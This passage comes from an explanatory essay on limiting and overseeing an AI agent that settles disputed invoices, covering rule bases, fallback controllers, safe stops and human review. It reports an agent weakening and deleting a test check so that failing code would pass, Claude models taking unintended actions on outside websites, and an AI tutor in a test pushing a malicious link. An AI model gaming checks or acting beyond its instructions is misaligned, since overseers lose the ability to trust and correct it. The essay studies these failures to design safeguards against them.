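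Another 113 reports came from one unbroken stretch in which the system never produced a script that could run. Lee recommends stopping after six or seven attempts. In this data, six would have been the better limit, because every genuine repair had succeeded by then and the deletion came on the seventh. A limit of six wouldn't have prevented the weakened check, which came on the fourth attempt, so Lee also wants a person to approve any change to what a test checks.

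Lee calls this a fundamental boundary that better models alone won't remove. The study can't establish that, because it covers one prototype in one environment and Lee, its only author, classified all the results. It does show that an exception handler can remove the evidence of an exception. The wholesaler should therefore give its agent read-only access to the delivery records, so that it can't change a recorded 38 crates to 40.

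It should also list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that Claude models had taken on outside websites, including one that their instructions hadn't ruled out.

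### Repairing one broken element

A very narrow limit is to let the agent replace one broken part of a script while the script keeps control. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, proposes this for tasks on websites:

1. A language model reads the page once and writes a plan that lists every step.
2. A person approves the plan, and an ordinary program carries it out without the model.
3. If the program can't find something, such as a button that has moved, it stops and sends the changed page to the model.
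4. The model returns the button's new location, and the program continues with the same steps in the same order.

The wholesaler could do the same when a supplier moves the order number on its invoices. The agent would report where the number is now, and the rules would match the invoice as usual. But if the agent pointed to the number of a different open order, the wholesaler might pay against the wrong one, which could be expensive. Chundru's models made a similar mistake when writing plans, sometimes choosing a prominent but wrong item on the page. They produced a valid plan in 101 of 110 attempts, but Chundru, who works for an automation vendor, didn't test the repair step.

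An agent under this limit can't resolve a case that has no broken part. If the supplier bills for 40 crates and the warehouse signed for 38, the rules can already find both numbers, so a new location for either one won't settle the dispute. The firm would have to hold most of its hard invoices or give them to clerks.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) gives the model a much broader question. When a tool fails, ordinary software looks for another route, such as a text message when email is down. The software calls the model only when no route is left, and the model then either chooses a lesser goal or escalates. In 19 test scenarios, this design got every result right with 9 calls to the model, compared with 123 for a design that consulted the model at each decision. But an agent with the wrong priorities could do the most damage when choosing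 a lesser goal. For example, if it can't pay a supplier, it might decide that marking the invoice as resolved is good enough.

### Choosing among prepared responses

The firm can prevent that by preparing the acceptable responses in advance. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a delivery drone. A small, fast model compares what the drone observes with records of normal flights. If something looks unusual, a large language model decides whether to continue or to use one of several recovery plans, such as landing in a nearby field. While it decides, the flight software keeps the drone on a path from which all the recovery plans are still possible, usually by slowing down.

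In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the recovery area that the language model chose. It did so in only 23% of scenarios with a planner that ignored the model's thinking time, and in 15% with one that began planning only after detecting the danger. The 100% figure shows that the drone could reach the chosen area, but not that the model chose the right one.

Sinha and colleagues tested the choice separately, on written descriptions of unusual air taxi situations. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, correctly judged whether to abandon the normal plan in 90% of cases, and it missed 11% of the dangerous situations. In their timing tests, it took 19 seconds on average to answer, while the drone simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but a firm should measure accuracy and speed on the same setup.

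The wholesaler could limit its agent to four responses: pay in full, pay only for the goods the warehouse signed for, reject the invoice, or hold it. Ordinary code should calculate the amount, because an agent that can enter any figure has thousands of possible responses instead of four.

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 hard invoices need a response that isn't on the agent's list, such as splitting a payment between two companies. With the earlier weights, holding all 500 would cost 500 units. If the agent picked a wrong response from the list every time, they would cost 5,000. If it recognised and held four in five but got the rest wrong, they would cost 1,400. Most of the cost therefore depends on whether the agent notices that nothing on the list fits. The firm has to test this, since some of the decision models described earlier rarely chose "other" even when it was the right answer.

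### Supplying judgements to a rule base

Another option is to give the agent no power to act. In most of the designs in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), rules determine which specific questions a language model is asked, whether each answer is accepted, and what follows from it. The wholesaler's rules could require the agent to say whether a letter announces a merger and to quote the relevant sentence. If the sentence isn't in the letter, the rules reject the answer.

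Handschuh and colleagues compared this combined approach with a model working alone on telephone triage, where the system decides how urgently a caller needs help. In 280 runs with 14 simulated callers, the model alone was more accurate at first, with 274 runs right against 243 for the combined approach. The combined approach's errors had a single cause, which the researchers found in its recorded judgements and corrected in one place. It then got 278 right. Because the researchers had used those callers to find the fault, the result on new callers is a fairer measure. There the combined approach got 199 out of 200 right, which is about as good as the model alone.

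The rules didn't make triage more accurate, but they made errors easier to find and fix, at a lower cost per call. Rules helped accuracy more in long procedures. When a model applied the rules itself in interviews of 96 questions, it was right in 31 of 60 runs, while the combination of model and rules made no mistakes in 770 runs of various lengths. In interviews of up to 48 questions, there was no measurable difference between the two.

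Strict rules can also reject correct answers. In another test, a small model extracted 60% of the information correctly on its own but only 45% with the rules, because correct values were rejected when they failed the quotation check. A correct judgement is also of little use if no rule covers it. For example, if the agent correctly reports that two companies claim the same payment but there is no rule for handling that, the firm still has to hold the invoice.

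A stricter variant takes a verdict from both the rules and the agent and adopts the more cautious one. Handschuh and colleagues report results from a hackathon entry that screened synthetic invoices, using a small language model and code checks:

| Who decided | Wrongly paid, of 300 | Wrongly paid, of 600 (earlier version, blind test) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
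| More cautious of the two | 0 | 29 |

The blind test is better evidence, because the builders added more checks after it. If the model and the checks had failed independently, the system would have wrongly paid about 98 of the 600 invoices, but it wrongly paid only 29. This looks like the negative correlation between failures that Littlewood and colleagues considered possible but unsafe to assume. The evidence is still weak, because the invoices were synthetic and Handschuh and colleagues didn't rerun the test.

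The combination held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. The bigger drawback for the wholesaler is that the agent can never release an invoice the rules have held, and those are the exceptions the firm wants it to settle. This variant is still useful for screening payments the rules would approve.

### Handing over to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, sends unfamiliar cases to the simpler of two controllers, the opposite of sending them to an AI agent. The complex controller runs the system in ordinary conditions because it performs well, even though nobody can fully verify it. The simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety if the complex one carried on, and the simple controller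 takes over before it would lose that ability.

The exception handler in the wholesaler's design has to finish jobs that the simple system can't do, while the simple controller in Simplex only has to prevent a disaster. The wholesaler can combine the two designs by letting the agent work on hard invoices and having simple code block any payment that could do serious damage.

For example, the code could hold every payment to a bank account that changed in the last 30 days, and stop all the agent's payments once they reach £50,000 in a day. The agent could then lose at most £50,000 in a day, however often it is wrong. The firm can confirm this by testing the code, without waiting 60 years for evidence about the agent. The limit doesn't depend on the router or the agent's confidence. The firm also needs a monthly limit, because an agent that stays just under the daily limit could still slowly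 ruin the firm.

The boundary is harder to set for payments than for aircraft. Engineers can often calculate from physics whether an aircraft can still recover, but whether the wholesaler can get a payment back depends on who received it. The simple controller also has few responses. Holding a payment isn't safe if it causes a hospital's supplier to stop deliveries, so the firm needs another prepared response, such as paying the undisputed part.

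### Designing the safe stop

All these limits rely on a safe stop when the right response isn't available, so the firm has to design that stop as carefully as the rest of the system.

The firm should put the invoice on hold before it calls the agent. If the agent then crashes, answers too late or returns something unreadable, the invoice stays on hold. Handschuh and colleagues found a hackathon system that instead recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model meant to judge an answer. They also describe a variant that uses the rules' verdict during an outage. That can make sense if holding everything would cost more than the mistakes the rules make alone, but the wholesaler's rules get 40% of hard invoices wrong.

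Stopping an agent partway through a case can leave some actions done and others blocked. If the agent has told a supplier to expect payment and the code then blocks the payment, the firm may not keep its promise. The agent should therefore prepare its letters and payments as drafts, and ordinary code should release them together once every check has passed.

Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restarted from an earlier state can repeat payments it has already made. Payment software often recognises a repeated request by its content, but a language model may word the request differently the second time. The wholesaler's payment system should instead identify each payment by supplier and invoice number, and refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

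A hold also needs a deadline and an owner. The system should tell the supplier about the delay and, if nobody has settled the invoice after, say, five working days, pass it to a named person. The firm can test this by switching the agent off on an ordinary afternoon and checking that the routed invoices stay on hold, suppliers are told about the delay, and no invoice is paid twice when the agent is switched back on.

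## Having people review the agent's decisions

A person eventually handles any invoice on hold. The firm can also involve a person earlier by having a clerk check each of the agent's decisions before any money goes out.

Routing only the hardest cases to the agent makes it practical for a person to check all of its decisions. Suppose a clerk needs one minute to check a decision on a routine invoice and six minutes on a hard one. If the agent decided all 100,000 invoices, checking them would take about 2,080 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. Checking only the 5,000 hard ones takes 500 hours, or two hours a day for about 20 invoices. The clerk also comes across errors more often, because about one in seven of the routed decisions is wrong, compared with one in 59 if the agent decided everything.

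The firm cuts the number of checks by 95% but the hours spent on them by only 76%, because each check is harder. Clerks get 8% of hard invoices wrong even when they work through them from scratch. The firm may learn the right answer only months later, when an auditor finds the mistake, or never. Reviewers also no longer handle the routine invoices from which earlier clerks learned what a normal one looks like.

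### Lost practice

The loss of practice is an old problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated what they could and left people to take over when something went wrong. Skills fade when people don't use them. People also struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need, and they acquire it only by working on the process and seeing the results. An operator therefore takes over with less practice than before, just when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

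Having people watch the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay proper attention to something that hardly ever changed for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log helps little, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are in a poor position to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

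The wholesaler's design strengthens the argument about skill. People in the plants Bainbridge described still handled the exceptions, but here the agent handles those too, so clerks lose practice at both routine and hard invoices. A clerk who joins next year may never settle a merger invoice by hand.

The argument about attention is weaker here. A reviewer sees about three wrong decisions a day, so errors aren't rare. The reviewer can also spend an hour thinking about an invoice, while a failing reactor needs a faster response. Whether the clerks can judge the agent's decisions depends on who is better at the job. The clerks currently are, with an error rate of 8% against the agent's 15%. If the next version of the agent gets 4% wrong, the firm will be asking clerks to correct a system that makes fewer errors than they do.

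### Combining people with a stronger AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested what people can add to an AI that usually does better than they do. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 people answered the same questions, with at least three people on each. The researchers dropped one set of questions because the AI got almost all of them right, and tested the combination of people and AI on 952 of the rest.

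The AI got 68.9% of these questions right, and a majority vote among the people got 49.9%. A router that used the confidence of both to choose between their answers got 69.3% right, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be luck.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would have chosen the people's answer on those questions and got about 78% right overall. The real router missed nearly all of the possible gain because confidence poorly predicted when people would do better. In the deception tests, which asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was acting suspiciously, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

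Human answers could help more on the questions where the AI was least confident. Xu and colleagues tested 122 of these questions, and the AI got 37.7% right. Always picking the correct answer when either the AI or the people had it would have raised the score to 53.3%. This possible gain of nearly 16 points supports reserving human effort for difficult cases.

The researchers then showed 46 participants the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions that the AI had got right:

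| | People alone | People shown the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the bottom row could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion. These participants were right 22% of the time, presumably because the AI's second answer was sometimes correct. Those who rejected its suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Participants also tended to fixate on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

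The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. If the rules already make the agent quote the sentence that announces a merger, the reviewer can find it in seconds. But the firm should be careful about letting the agent decide what the reviewer looks at. In another version of the test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help only where it was unsure. When it reviewed a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, it produced ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about the tutor's behaviour. This method got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the fields that the agent marks as doubtful could approve a correctly calculated payment to a fraudster.

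People did notice some things the AI missed. They were better at spotting social tricks, such as steering a researcher towards giving out an email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical ones, such as suspicious links. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a clerk's time is better spent on an oddly insistent letter than on complicated arithmetic.

The participants weren't specialists, so the wholesaler's clerks, who know the suppliers and the paperwork, may do better than these results suggest. But a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would probably leave even specialists fewer errors to find.

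### Drifting towards the AI's answer

Reviewers can still change their minds after seeing the AI's view, even if they are asked to commit to an answer first as a safeguard. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which participants first gave their own answers to two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

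In one experiment, 192 people recorded their answers, questioned the AI in a chat and could then revise their answers. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose even when the AI was wrong, though by less. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

Half of these participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, but those who read them did better than the others when the AI was wrong. That is encouraging, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

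In the other experiment, 106 freelancers had more time. After seeing the AI's answer, they researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among the 39 who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten people who never saw an AI answer were about as accurate on average, at 73%, but varied much more. Two did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all of the freelancers. With only ten people, the wider spread may be chance, but it would make sense if seeing the AI's answer pulls both good and bad reviewers towards the AI's accuracy.

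Other research is more favourable to review. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better. The wholesaler's clerks are better than its agent on hard invoices, so review has a reasonable chance of helping for now. However, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone on out-of-distribution cases.

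A reviewer's trust also depends on which mistakes they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

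The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate stayed the same, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, so the bids fell much less than the tool's value did. (Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain why some bid so little.)

The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. In a survey, though, people's expectations of how well AI would work for them changed more unfavourably after easy failures, as the researchers had expected. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool rather than skill at finding its errors. Still, the wholesaler shouldn't assume that a reviewer who sees the agent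 misread a plain total will take it as a serious warning. Showing reviewers the agent's measured error rate for each type of invoice would be safer.

### When review does harm

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the agent's 750 errors but also overturns 3% of its 4,250 right answers. That leaves 450 of the agent's errors and adds about 128 new ones, so review reduces the total from 750 to about 578. Clerks who settled all 5,000 invoices from scratch would make only 400 errors, but they would need more time.

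Let $e$ be the agent's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $o$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if

$$c\,e > o\,(1-e)$$

If the agent's error rate is 15% and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer overturns more than about 7.1% of the right answers. Review can also become harmful as the agent improves. If the reviewer catches 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers, this happens once the agent's error rate falls below about 7%.

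The wholesaler's hard invoices include some on each side of that point. The agent errs on 5% of one group of 3,000 and on 30% of the other 2,000:

| Invoices reviewed | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| All 5,000 | 300 | 128 | 578 |
| Only the 2,000 with a 30% error rate | 240 | 42 | 552 |

Reviewing fewer invoices gives a better result, because on the other 3,000 the reviewer catches 60 errors and creates about 86.

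In the test by Xu and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's two answers were right on 24.6% of the questions it got wrong, but wrong on 39.1% of those it got right. Because the AI was wrong on 62% of the questions, the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out, and people were about as accurate as the AI. At the wholesaler, the same rates would triple the agent's errors to about 2,230. Trained clerks should do much better than that, but the firm has to measure both rates to know whether review is helping.

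Mistaken objections cost the firm much less if reviewers can hold an invoice but not overturn the agent's decision. At the earlier prices, an error costs £50 and a hold costs £5, including the work of settling the invoice later. Catching 300 errors then saves £13,500 after paying for those holds, and the 128 needless holds cost about £640. Reviewers could object to 64% of the agent's right answers before review cost more than it saved.

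That leaves out the reviewer's time. At £15 an hour, six minutes cost £1.50, so reviewing all 5,000 invoices costs £7,500. Before wages, review that can only hold invoices saves about £12,900, and review that overturns decisions saves about £8,600. But most of these savings come from the 2,000 invoices with a 30% error rate. The firm should hold all of those, because a reviewer would still let 360 errors through. On the other 3,000, even review that can only hold invoices saves 76p per invoice. That review would be worth its £1.50 cost only if an error cost more than about £87, so the firm should review the large payments in that group and leave the small ones to the agent.

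A second AI model could check the agent more cheaply, but it would probably share some of the agent's errors.

### The San Francisco power cut

An average of 20 invoices a day is a poor guide to how many reviewers the firm needs, because a single event can make many cases unfamiliar at once. This happened to Waymo, a driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark.

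Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day, the cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's regulator that some lights were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them at dark lights. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

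Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough when cars request help rarely and at different times, but not when hundreds meet the same problem in the same hour. Waymo's arrangements may not be typical, since an inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices for remote assistance vary significantly between companies.

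The delays also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it's hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a later hearing and agreed that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

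Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems right. Waiting for confirmation is cautious when the answer comes in seconds, but a car that waits for minutes at a junction hasn't made a safe stop. Pulling over and parking would have been safer, but Waymo did not step up its efforts to park or recall its cars until about an hour after the surge began.

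Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which answers the question once for all the cars there, so they need to send fewer requests. But a mistake in that answer could affect every car in the area.

The wholesaler could have a similar burst. Suppose its reviewers can check 30 invoices a day and normally receive 20. A new tax then sends an extra 300 invoices a day to the agent for one working week. By Friday evening, 1,450 are waiting for review. Once volume returns to normal, the reviewers can clear only ten of these a day, so they would need 145 working days, or about seven months, to catch up.

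Nearly all of these invoices raise the same question, so instead of working through them one at a time, the firm should hold them, have a tax specialist answer the question once, and write the answer into the rules. If the firm still wants the agent to process the invoices, it should check a random sample before releasing any payments. Thirty invoices should be enough to show whether the agent has misunderstood the tax.

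### Procedures for reviewers

People drift towards the AI's answer even after giving their own, so software should compare the two answers instead. A clerk decides on the invoice without seeing the agent's decision, and the software holds the invoice if they differ. If the clerk and the agent make unrelated mistakes, both will be wrong on only about 60 of the 5,000 invoices. If the clerk's mistakes all fall on invoices where the agent gives the same wrong answer, 400 errors get through, still fewer than the 578 that ordinary review leaves.

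This takes longer, because the clerk does the whole job and somebody must settle the disagreements, about 1,030 a year if the mistakes are unrelated. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made results worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The firm could therefore use this procedure only for large payments and for a random sample of the rest, to see how many errors ordinary reviewers miss.

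For ordinary review, the agent could present the arguments for paying and for holding without indicating which it prefers. A similar approach, giving people arguments for both answers, helped them when the AI was wrong. People also tend to fix on whichever answer comes first, so the software should vary the order.

The firm can test whether review is working by planting cases. It puts an old invoice with a known answer into the queue, attaches a wrong decision, and records whether the reviewer catches it. Measuring a catch rate of 40% to within 10 points takes about 92 planted errors, or two a week for most of a year. The firm should also plant some unusual decisions that are correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual. The payment system has to block payment on every planted case.

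Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it. In the wholesaler's queue, two planted errors a week would raise the share of wrong decisions only from 15% to about 17%. But if the agent's real error rate were 1%, the same two planted errors would roughly triple the errors that reviewers see. The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that people would then rely on the agent less, and they might overturn more of its right answers. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted should reduce this problem.

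Reviewers also need a limit on their workload. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people are more likely to accept a machine's answer uncritically when they have more to think about. That supports a limit but doesn't establish what it should be. The firm could start with half-hour sessions and compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a session, and on quiet and busy days. The firm would need more than two planted errors a week for a clear result.

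Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift to keep them in practice. The wholesaler's random audit already gives its clerks about four invoices a day to settle without seeing the rules' result. Nearly all of these are routine, so the firm should add a few hard ones and tell the clerks how they did once the right answer is known.

When the queue is full, the firm should send new invoices straight to the safe stop rather than release payments without review or raise the reviewers' daily limit. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and holding most invoices for a few days is both.

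The firm also needs an alert based on how fast invoices arrive, because a full queue is a late warning. During the burst of tax invoices, a queue with room for 150 would fill on the first day, while an alert set at ten routed invoices an hour would go off that morning. Whoever receives the alert should have the authority to hold a whole type of invoice at once, and shouldn't be one of the reviewers, who will already be busy.
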